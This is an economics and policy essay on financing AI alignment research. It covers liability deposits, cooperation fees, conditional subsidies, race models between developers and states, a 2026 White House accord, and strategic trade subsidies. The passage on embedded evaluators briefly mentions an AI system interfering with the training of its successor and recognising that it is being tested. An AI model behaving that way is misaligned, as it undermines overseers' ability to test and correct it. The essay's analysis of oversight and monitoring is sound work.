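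The size of the deposit is still the weakest point. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would discourage some early releases, and would work best for disasters that are serious but survivable. The scheme also requires a reliable certificate, which public research could support with better tests.

### A fee that pays for alignment research

A penalty can also finance a subsidy. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a voluntary body that helps developers share computing power, data and discoveries. Because such cooperation speeds up AI, the body would charge a Pigouvian fee, meaning one equal to the extra harm it expects, and spend the money on alignment research.

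Suppose two developers would gain $20 billion by cooperating, but the speed-up would raise the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The fee is $10 billion, so they come out $10 billion ahead. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the fee is $100 billion and they don't cooperate. The state pays nothing. If the developers could arrange the first deal themselves for $5 billion, they would avoid the fee, and alignment research would get nothing. Kapelko assumes that arranging a first deal directly costs more than the fee. Developers that have already worked together through the body could bypass it for later deals, but Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from future deals to stop them.

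The plan also fails if too much of the funded research improves capability. Kapelko derives a critical share for this leakage. Above that share, no increase in funding lets safety catch up before the leading developer is ready to release. In a stricter version of the calculation, a large enough fund does more harm than good if there is any leakage.

Kapelko would measure leakage using Ren and colleagues' correlations between safety and capability scores, but these cannot show what a single project would do. Nobody knows the expected damage well enough to set the fee. The most serious weakness is that developers rarely cooperate in this way now, so the body would cause the speed-up it charges for. That speed-up would come at once, while the research might take years to help.

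A government that faces several of these problems will need more than one instrument. Grants can fund work on a new safety method but cannot make developers use it, and fines can push developers to use the method only once it exists.

| Instrument | Missing knowledge | Unused knowledge | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Best for open questions | Little effect unless they pay for testing and installation | Developers may turn safety gains into speed |
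| State institute | Good for long projects and independent tests | Helps if developers give it access | Helps if its tests support penalties |
| Safety tax credit | Pays mainly for work developers choose | Helps if it covers the cost of using safeguards | Little effect; general research relief may make it worse |
| Prize | Good if judges can recognise the answer | Little effect | Little effect |
| Purchase commitment | Too weak for distant research | Good if the government is a large customer | Adds revenue that may pay for capability |
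| Fines and audits | Encourage research only indirectly | Strong if inspectors can detect neglect | Help if they apply to every competitor |
| Liability with a deposit | Encourages research only indirectly | Strong for damage a developer can pay for | Helps, up to the size of the deposit |
| Fee on cooperation | Funds research, if little leaks into capability | No direct effect | May speed it up before the research helps |

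## Making funders' and developers' commitments hold

Grants, deposits and purchase commitments work only if people believe that the promises behind them will be kept. A promise is time-inconsistent if it is worth making today but won't be worth keeping when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected happens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used patents as an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Once an invention exists, society gains if everyone can copy it, so the government is tempted to cancel the patent. Inventors who expect this will invent less.

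Funders of alignment research face a similar temptation, and so do developers that accept public money in return for being careful.

### A funder that may not come back

Suppose a mathematician would lose £60,000 in income by taking a year to retrain for alignment research, and a publicly funded post would then be worth £15,000 a year more to her than her present job. (These figures are invented.) A three-year grant would make up only £45,000 of the loss, so she would move only if she thought she had at least a one in three chance of a second such grant.

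The government wants a mathematician who is considering retraining for alignment research to expect a second grant after her first. But once she has retrained, it can save money by ending the programme and still have three years of her work. Other mathematicians will notice, so AISI's retreat from a second round of the Alignment Project makes the next such promise harder to believe.

A five-year grant would solve the problem in this example, since it is worth £75,000 to her without any renewal. A government can also give an independent foundation several years' money upfront, which a later minister would find harder to take back than to cut an item in an annual budget. But the field may change. If AI agents take over most experiments within two years, a ten-year commitment to hire people for those experiments would waste money. The government should therefore fix the amount and duration but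 let the foundation change the topics.

### Paying only while the developer keeps its word

A developer will readily promise to use 15% of its computing power for safety research if the promise brings in public money. Once it has the money and a rival is catching up, it may gain more by moving that computing power to capability research. Under a conditional subsidy, the government pays only if the recipient keeps a stated, checkable safety commitment.

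Suppose a developer would gain $400 million by breaking its commitment. The government has a 50% chance of detecting the breach, and would then withdraw future support worth $300 million. The developer's expected loss is only $150 million, so it breaks the commitment. If it also had to repay $500 million when caught, it would have a 50% chance of losing $800 million. Its expected loss would then be $400 million, equal to the gain.

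In general, the repayable amount must be at least

*G*/*p* − *F*

where *G* is the gain from breaking the commitment, *p* is the probability that the developer loses the money if it does, and *F* is the value of future support. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Repayable amount needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | $500 million |
| The government detects 80% of breaches | $200 million |
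| The government detects 25% of breaches | $1.3 billion |
| The government forgives 40% of the breaches it detects | $1.03 billion |
| Future support has only a 50% chance of arriving anyway | $650 million |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 10% of the time | $700 million |
| Breaking the commitment gains $4 billion | $7.7 billion |

The government's threat to withdraw support from a developer that breaks its commitments is time-inconsistent. After a breach, carrying out the threat could close the developer's remaining safety projects, so a minister may prefer to forgive the breach and renegotiate. An independent custodian with written instructions is less likely to give way. The government's doubtful reputation as a funder also weakens the threat, because a developer won't fear losing support it never expected to receive.

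The repayable $500 million could be an extra grant, but taxpayers would then pay the full amount if the developer kept its commitments. They would pay less if the developer deposited its own $500 million instead. At 5% interest, the deposit would cost the developer $25 million a year, and the subsidy would only have to be large enough to make joining worthwhile.

### What a funder can check

Payroll records show how many safety staff a developer employs, but the number depends on who counts as safety staff, as in the earlier example of 20 or 220 alignment researchers. The contract should therefore list the projects that count as safety work and let an auditor interview some of the staff.

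Computing power leaves better evidence, in data-centre logs and suppliers' bills. But to check what share of it goes to safety, an auditor needs to know the total, including machines the developer rents elsewhere. A developer could use 15% of its main data centre for safety and run its largest capability experiments in another.

Releases are public, so a condition such as "no release before an outside test" is easy to check. But the developer may already have used the system internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished system come too late for some of the worst risks, such as a system that interferes with the training of its successor. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own monitoring, and a system may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research recommends embedded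 evaluators, meaning outsiders with about the same access as an employee, and wants to do this work itself.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would suit a conditional subsidy well, because specific claims can be disproved. Nobody can prove that a developer has failed to "take safety seriously", but finding one unmonitored system would disprove its claim to monitor all its systems.

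### Why each developer waits for the other to stop

Developers also need to be able to check each other's commitments. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh examine why in *Racing to Ruin*, their model of two firms that can each stop for good.

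When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they advance. A firm weighs the extra profit from advancing a little further against the added risk of a disaster that would end all its profits. At some point, advancing isn't worth the risk even if the rival's technology stays where it is. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. Both firms advance at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started.

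These limits can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, if we read their unit of time as a year, the rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. When two firms are level, advancing raises profits at a rate of 80% a year, of which 50 points come from taking business from the rival. They go on for at most 3.5 years, until the rate of disaster is also 80%. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 years. By the model's formulas, the chance of a disaster before they stop is 78% at the upper limit and 44% at the lower one.

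Alignment research can backfire in this example. Research that halves the rate of disaster at every level of technology would cut the chance of disaster from 78% to 53% if the firms still stopped after 3.5 years. But the rate would then take longer to reach 80%, so the upper limit would move to 5.2 years, where the chance of disaster is 83%. The offset share is about 120%.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped can make the firms go further or never stop. A firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and remains exposed to disaster until the rival finds out and stops too. Even when each firm would learn of the other's stop soon enough for both to stop, each first waits for the other, so they go past the upper limit. When detection is already fast, halving the average delay roughly halves the maximum expected overshoot.

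A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop. The table uses the values from another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, again with years as the unit. I calculated the entries from their formulas.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Firm sees a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop | Firm sees a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Willing firms may stop at once or race forever | At most a 10% chance that two willing firms race forever |
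| 1 year | Both race forever | At most 2% |
| 6 months | At most a 59% chance that two willing firms race forever | At most 1% |

When firms deeply distrust each other, cutting the delay in confirmation from three years to one removes the chance that they will stop together. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, because the wait is shorter. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if confirmation comes much faster than that. The example assumes a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, which gives firms unusually strong reasons to stop. With a less dangerous technology, they would need more trust.

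A government that pays for monitoring should try to make it fast from the start and use it to show that each developer is willing to stop. A few inspections whose results arrive a year later could be worse than no monitoring.

### Slowing down without stopping for good

In a second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms slow down and speed up again, as real developers can. A safety threshold marks how capable an AI can be before it becomes dangerous, and it rises at a steady speed as safety research advances. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Each firm keeps pacing itself because it expects the other to race if it speeds up.

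How well this works depends on the rate of disaster above the threshold. If the rate is low, a firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If it is high, a firm would slow down even against a rival that always races. In between, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The firms may also hide new systems before releasing them, which lets one build a lead before its rival can respond. For an illustration, suppose the rate of disaster is constant above the threshold, and safety advances at 60% of the firms' top speed. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at 25%, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

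| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Longest secrecy at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 9% a year | They cannot, even with no secrecy |
| 11% a year | 8 months |
| 15% a year | 4 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any length |

At 11%, embedded evaluators who shortened secrecy from a year to six months would make pacing possible. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, as an example of such an evaluator. Better monitoring still wouldn't guarantee restraint, because whenever there is secrecy in this model, both firms racing is also a possible outcome.

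Alignment research can achieve the same thing. When the rate of disaster is 11%, research that raises the safe speed from 60% to 70% of top speed lets firms keep pacing with up to 4.5 years of secrecy instead of 8 months. But research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold has the opposite effect, because lowering the rate of disaster from 11% to 9% removes the firms' reason to pace. So a funder would prefer work that lets developers build more capable systems safely over work that makes going too fast less dangerous. In practice, one project may do both.

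The model has no funder, and Fudenberg and Koh assume a speed for safety research. They find that if danger grows gradually above the threshold, the firms may race even when safety advances nearly as fast as the firms can.

### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord is one page long and voluntary, and the president described it as "self-policing".

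Gan used the three-company race described earlier to analyze the accord and concluded that the accord would not slow the race. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

To explain that gain, Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. Under a common rule that binds all three companies, the delay would have to cut cumulative hazard, a measure of danger added up over time, by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the wait. A company acting alone would require 0.5 points more because it ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals, and another 7.5 points because delay lowers its chance of winning the market. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule, so the companies finish in 18 months instead of 69.

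Gan inferred the 7.5 points by assuming that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research and calculating how strong competition must be to explain that. The share of the extra risk from racing that he attributes to competition for the market also depends on the order of his calculation. It is 91% if he removes competition first, but only 39% if he first makes companies count the danger to their rivals. The average is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

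The accord's audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more or better safety work. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 66%. The risk would have fallen to 63% if the companies had not sped up in response, so the speed-up cancels about a quarter of the reduction, far below the 120% in the example from *Racing to Ruin*. Companies have less room to respond in Gan's model, where they end at a fixed level of capability, than in *Racing to Ruin*, where they decide how far to go.

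One company slowing down alone does little to reduce the risk. If only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three follow the rule, the risk falls to 6%.

Buying that restraint with a subsidy would be very expensive. By Gan's formulas, a company moving at the same pace as its competitors could speed up slightly and raise the value of its whole business by about 2.7% for each month saved. For a company that values its prospects at $500 billion (an invented figure), that is about $13 billion a month. Public money would achieve much more if it paid inspectors to check compliance with a binding rule. They would have to measure capability research as well as safety research, because a secret advance still improves a company's chance of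 winning.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately so that none can get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

### What developers have done with their promises

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people. Both leaders of the team created for this work left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had published neither its total computing power nor a timetable. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded because the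 amount was fixed. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total.

Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the change came in February 2026 and that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency, because a promise to pause is easy to make when a pause seems far off but hard to keep when a rival is close behind.

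In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, though he hoped they were a first step towards it.

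The companies also negotiated over what evaluators may publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information and evaluators may disclose any major cuts. Some cuts are reasonable, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But the same details may show how dangerous a system is, so a funder should have somebody outside the company settle disputes over cuts.

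Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the conditions of a subsidy should protect staff who answer an evaluator's questions.

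Another weakness is that some evaluators depend on developers for income. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would pay their own costs. Public money could be especially useful here because a government-paid evaluator doesn't lose income by reporting a breach. A team of 20 at £200,000 each (invented figures) would cost £4 million a year per developer. In the conditional subsidy above, a team that raised the detection rate from 50% to 80% would cut the necessary deposit by $300 million.

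The accord now has dates that outsiders can check. After meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. A company could meet all these deadlines without slowing its capability research. A government that wanted more could require companies, as a condition of future support, to publish the auditors' findings and give access to records of computing power that would show how fast each company is moving.

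## Allowing for rival countries and their subsidies

The White House accord binds no foreign developer, and foreign governments may respond to an alignment subsidy with their own. Research that makes safety cheaper for a country's AI companies also makes them more competitive abroad, even if the government doesn't intend it. Public support for research is a strategic R&D subsidy when the government intends it to shift profits from foreign firms to domestic ones. Economists explained in the early 1980s why such subsidies tempt every country and can leave the countries that pay them worse off. Their models don't include accidents, so a funder of alignment research also needs the more recent models of states racing to deploy a dangerous technology.

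### Why one country's subsidy invites another's

In *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983), Barbara Spencer and James Brander argue that a research subsidy leads the home firm to do more research, which lowers its production costs. The foreign firm then faces a stronger competitor and produces less. Brander and Spencer's *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1984) showed the same effect in a simpler case, where the government pays the firm for each unit it exports.

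Their model has one firm in each of two countries. Both firms make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. The governments set their subsidies before the firms choose their output, and this order is essential. Without a subsidy, a rival would ignore a firm's threat to flood the market, because carrying out the threat would cost the firm money. A subsidy makes the expansion profitable, so the rival believes the threat and cuts back.

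In an invented example, the price is 12 above unit cost when nobody sells anything, and falls by 1 for each unit sold. If the home firm makes *x* units and the foreign firm makes *y*, each unit earns 12 − *x* − *y*. The home firm's profit is highest when

*x* = (12 − *y*)/2

The foreign firm follows the same rule, so each makes 4 units. Each unit earns 4, and each country gains 16.

If the home government pays its firm 3 per unit, the firm's best output becomes (15 − *y*)/2, and the two firms make 6 and 3 units. Both now earn only 3 per unit from buyers, so the home firm makes 18 from buyers and another 18 from taxpayers. The taxpayers' 18 is a transfer within the country, so the country's net gain is 18, up from 16. The foreign country's gain drops from 16 to 9. The home country gains from the subsidy only because the foreign firm cuts its output. Brander and Spencer point out that a country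 whose firm had no foreign competitor would always lose by subsidising its exports.

The foreign government has the same incentive. If each government chooses its best subsidy given what the other pays, both pay 2.4 per unit and the two countries end up worse off than when they started.

| Subsidies | Home output | Foreign output | Total output | Home country's gain | Foreign country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
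| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Home pays 3 per unit | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Both pay 2.4 per unit | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

Neither country would gain by ending its subsidy alone. If the home government dropped its subsidy of 2.4 per unit while the foreign government kept paying, the home country's gain would fall further, to 10.24. The two governments would do best by agreeing to *tax* exports at 3 per unit, which would give each country 18. But each would then want to break the agreement, and Brander and Spencer expected international rules against subsidies to need regular reinforcement.

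The subsidies lower prices for customers in the third country. In the example, these customers gain about 14 when both governments subsidise, which is more than the 9 that the exporting countries lose between them. The world as a whole would therefore gain if the product were something like refrigerators. But AI systems might cause an accident, so the extra 1.6 units also add danger, and the world loses overall if the expected harm is more than 3.2 per unit.

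### When the subsidy pays for safety research

The same example can show what happens when a government funds alignment research. Let output be the amount of advanced AI each developer builds and sells, and suppose a new method reduces the safety tax by 3 per unit. To the developer, this is the same as any other cost saving of 3 per unit.

If the home developer keeps the method to itself, the outputs are again 6 and 3. The home developer earns a profit of 36 before research costs, and the foreign developer earns 9. If the government has the method published, both developers save 3 per unit, and each makes 5 units and earns 25. Total output rises to 10, more than under any of the subsidies in the table, without either developer taking business from the other.

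Whether the extra output is dangerous depends on how much the method reduces harm per unit. In the next table, harm starts at 1 per unit, or 8 in total, and only the developers who have the method are assumed to become safer.

| Fall in harm per unit | Total harm if only the home developer has the method | Total harm if both have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 10 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 9 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
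| 50% | 6 | 5 |

The top row describes research that makes existing safeguards cheaper but no more effective. Developers already used those safeguards, so the saving only helps them build more. With a published method, total harm falls only if harm per unit falls by more than 20%. Publication works well when harm per unit falls by 50%. Total harm then drops from 8 to 5. It would have dropped to 4 if developers had not expanded, so the offset share is 25%.

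In this example, publishing the method is safer than keeping it secret if it reduces harm per unit by more than 25%. For smaller improvements, secrecy does less damage because only one developer expands and the other shrinks. This counts against requiring publication in those cases, though it assumes that foreign developers would never discover an unpublished method themselves.

A government that cares only about its own country's profits would choose secrecy in every row. Keeping the method at home raises those profits from 16 to 36, while publishing it raises them only to 25. Before counting harm, but including the benefit to customers, publication is worth 36 to the world and secrecy 21.5. The country that pays for published research therefore receives 9 of the 36 it creates, so countries face the same public-good problem as companies.

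Supporters of national AI subsidies sometimes argue that powerful AI is safer in their own country's hands. In the example, a subsidy of 3 adds 2 units of home output and removes 1 unit of foreign output, so it reduces total harm only if each foreign unit is more than twice as harmful as a home unit. If each foreign unit causes harm of 4 and each home unit causes harm of 1, the subsidy lowers total harm from 20 to 18. But if the foreign government responds and both governments pay subsidies of 2.4, total harm rises to 24.

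### How far the case for strategic subsidies holds up

The result depends on how firms compete. In the example they choose quantities, as developers might if they had to reserve data centres and chips well in advance. Eaton and Grossman, in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986), found that when firms set prices instead, the best policy is generally an export tax.

To see why, consider an invented case in which two developers sell slightly different AI services that cost nothing to produce. Each developer's sales are 12, minus three times its own price, plus twice its rival's price. Without intervention, both charge 3 and each country gains 27. If the home country subsidizes its developer by 1 per unit, that developer cuts its price and the rival responds by cutting its own. The home country's gain falls to 25.1 and the rival country's to 23.7. If the home country instead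 taxes its developer by 1 per unit, both developers charge more, and the gains rise to 27.4 and 30.5. Developers that keep undercutting each other's prices for similar services may be closer to this case than to the first.

This objection is weaker against research subsidies than against export subsidies. Staiger and Bagwell (1990), in *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries*, found that a country has a strategic reason to subsidise research that tends to lower a firm's costs, whether firms compete on price or on quantity. That reason disappears if the research changes only how uncertain those costs are, not their average. Some alignment research may be like that. A method that made a developer's repair costs more predictable without lowering them on average would give a government no strategic reason to fund it, though it might still be worth funding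 for safety.

In *Robust rules for industrial policy in open economies*, Leahy and Neary similarly found the case for subsidizing investment in general reasonably robust in practice, under either kind of competition and with or without spillovers.

A country with several developers has less reason to subsidise them, since part of what each one wins comes from the others. In the export example, one home firm needs a subsidy of 3 to reach the country's best output of 6 units. Two home firms competing with one foreign firm already make 6 units, 3 each, without a subsidy. With three home firms, the country would do better to tax them. Staiger and Bagwell describe a similar reason to tax research that lowers average costs when a country has more than one firm. *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policies in Battles for Monopoly* extends this reasoning to research races in which the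 winner takes the whole market. The United States has several frontier developers, so the reasoning applies to it much more than to a country with a single national champion.

Industries also compete for workers and materials. Dixit and Grossman's *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries* examines subsidies when several industries need the same scarce input, and Brander and Spencer acknowledge that this shared need may weaken the case for supporting any one of them. If AI developers and chip designers need the same few engineers, helping one group win foreign sales may reduce the other group's foreign sales.

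The government's ability to commit to a subsidy also matters, because it may want to change the subsidy after firms invest, a problem called time inconsistency. If the home firm in the export example cuts its unit cost by 2 before the government sets the subsidy, the government's best subsidy rises from 3 to 4 per unit, because a stronger firm can take more business from its rival. A firm that knows this will spend more on cutting costs than the savings justify. In *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, Leahy and Neary found that the best research subsidy is lower when firms can act strategically towards the government in this way.

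Even a successful subsidy has to cover the cost of raising taxes. The home country gains 2 in the example only if each unit of tax revenue costs the economy 1. If it costs 1.2, the country ends up with 14.4, less than the 16 it had without a subsidy. If it costs more than about 1.33, no export subsidy is worthwhile, however small. Brander and Spencer also worried that firms would use the theory to lobby for wasteful subsidies.

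None of these trade models includes a disaster that harms every country. Adding one to the export example weakens the temptation to subsidise. If each unit sold by either firm brings the home country an expected harm of *h*, its best subsidy, when the foreign government pays none, is

3 − 0.75*h*

With a harm of 2 per unit, the best subsidy is 1.5. At 4 it is zero, and above that the government would tax its own exporter. But a government that counts only harm at home will subsidise too much, because part of the damage falls on other countries. A government that underestimates *h* will also subsidise too much.

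### Export support for AI

In July 2025, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. The program invites groups of companies to offer foreign customers complete packages, from chips and data centres to AI models and applications, and the order directs federal agencies to support them with loans, guarantees and other aid. Cheap credit works much like the payment per unit in the export example. If a foreign buyer borrows $1 billion for an American system at 6% interest instead of 8%, it saves $20 million in the first year, so the American supplier can sell more or charge more.

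Support of this kind spreads AI without making it safer. A government could change that by offering the cheaper loan only for systems that pass an independent safety test. Buyers would then have a reason to ask for the test. But if another country offered equally cheap credit with no test, some buyers would go there, so the condition would work best if the main exporting countries shared it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how the United States supports its chip industry and restricts sales of advanced chips to China, while the Chinese state invests heavily in domestic chip production. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to make chips in the United States and bars those companies from building new factories in China for the most advanced chips.

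Export restrictions affect the race differently from subsidies. In the export example, a restriction that raises the foreign firm's unit cost by 3 increases the home firm's output from 4 to 5 and cuts the foreign firm's from 4 to 2. The home country's gain from this product rises to 25, and total output falls from 8 to 7, whereas the subsidy raised it to 9. The foreign government can undo this by paying its firm 3 per unit, which returns both firms to 4 units at a cost of 12 to foreign taxpayers. The example leaves out the sales that home chip makers lose. It also leaves out any increase in hostility between the two countries, which matters a great deal in the race models below.

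Importing countries and rival exporters can retaliate too. In *Capital subsidies* (Spencer, 1988), a $1 tariff exactly offsets a $1 export subsidy on each unit. An importing country may want to charge a tariff even if nobody subsidises the product, because part of the exporters' profit then goes to its treasury. If the third country in the example chose its best tariff, its revenue would be 18 without export subsidies and 23.5 with them. The subsidies would mostly benefit that country, and each exporting country's gain would fall from 9 to 5.9.

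International trade rules also limit open export subsidies. Spencer noted that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade already outlawed them for most manufactured goods, so governments rarely used them for those goods. In November 1997, the European Union announced it would complain to the World Trade Organization about an American tax exemption for export profits. Desai and Hines found in *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies* that American exporters' share prices fell sharply on the news. Investors apparently thought the subsidy was valuable and the complaint might end it. Grants to universities that publish their results are probably less likely to provoke such a dispute than cheap loans for exports, because foreign companies can use the results too.

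### Safety research in a race between states

Governments may want powerful AI for military and political advantage as well as for export profits. Stafford and colleagues model two states racing to use such a technology. Each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by chance from one period to the next. In every period it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can win without risking a disaster.

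A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by *e*, the enmity term from the earlier race between companies. Here *e* is below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. A race can have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues focus on the safest.

In one of their cases, enmity is 0.3 and one state begins a level ahead. What the states do depends on how likely the most capable version is to cause a disaster each time a state tries it:

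- Above about 20%, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker, safer version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits until it catches up, and then both deploy the most capable version.
- Below about 17%, both deploy the most capable version they have at once.

Safety research can therefore increase the risk of disaster. If it reduces the danger of the most capable version from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster in the model rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states stop waiting. Even a reduction to 6% would leave the overall risk at about 6%, above the original 4%. The model allows only three levels of knowledge, which makes the jumps sharper than they would be in reality, but the effect has the same direction as in Trammell's model of a single developer.

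Higher enmity makes safety research more likely to reduce the overall risk. Bitter rivals deploy their most capable systems even when these are very dangerous, so the research has less restraint to remove. Similarly, in the safety-performance tradeoff model, research may help most at careless companies. In the enmity model, however, more hostility never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

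Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could avoid the problem by sometimes holding back a partial improvement until they can make the most powerful version much safer, or by working on the weaker version so that states have a safer substitute. For example, major powers have so far refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly from fear of accidents. A modest improvement might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough, while better systems that keep a person in control might make them less likely to field autonomous ones.

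The model leaves out some drawbacks of withholding results. Other researchers cannot check or build on an unpublished method, and a state may deploy the dangerous system anyway for reasons unknown to outsiders. Before delaying publication, a funder would need good evidence that states were waiting to deploy because of safety concerns and not because they lacked chips.

A close race can also be safer than an uneven one. When enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard gambles on it. Catching up lowers the risk in this case, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to justify helping one great power or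 hindering another, and think reducing enmity may work better. Their paper is a preliminary draft from 2022, as are the two papers on international races discussed next.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading state could also offer to share some of its technology with a state that is behind if that state stays out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) base this idea on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power, some of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies, also contributed, and some critics think civilian help has spread weapons technology.

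In Stafford and Trager's model, two states can each pay for AI research in every period. A discovery brings immediate benefits and might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. A state that receives a technology its rival has already tested can use it without risking these accidents.

Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the deal ends and they race.

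The leader could offer cash instead, but the laggard would have little reason to accept. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it could stop paying, and the laggard would be too weak to punish it by racing. Paying everything at the start doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology solves both problems by keeping the laggard close enough that its threat to race stays believable.

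The size of the gap between leader and laggard often decides whether a deal is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a leader that keeps it, but only 0.45 to each state once they share it. The laggard's research costs it 1 per period and causes accidents that lower each state's payoff by an average of 0.25. The two states cooperate only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to accept the deal, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is too confident of winning to offer one.

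This narrow range appears when the everyday benefits of AI are fairly large and much depends on who gets transformative AI first. If the everyday benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. If accidents are severe enough, the leader may keep sharing even with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, just to prevent it from causing accidents. If the everyday benefits are very large, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard.

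The bargain works because the leader can stop sharing. Published alignment research therefore cannot serve as the leader's side of the deal, since nobody can withdraw a result that is already public. A government that funds alignment research could publish its safety methods and bargain with something else, such as access to its AI systems for medicine or science. Even that could make the laggard more capable, just as help with civilian nuclear programs may have taught some countries skills useful for weapons.

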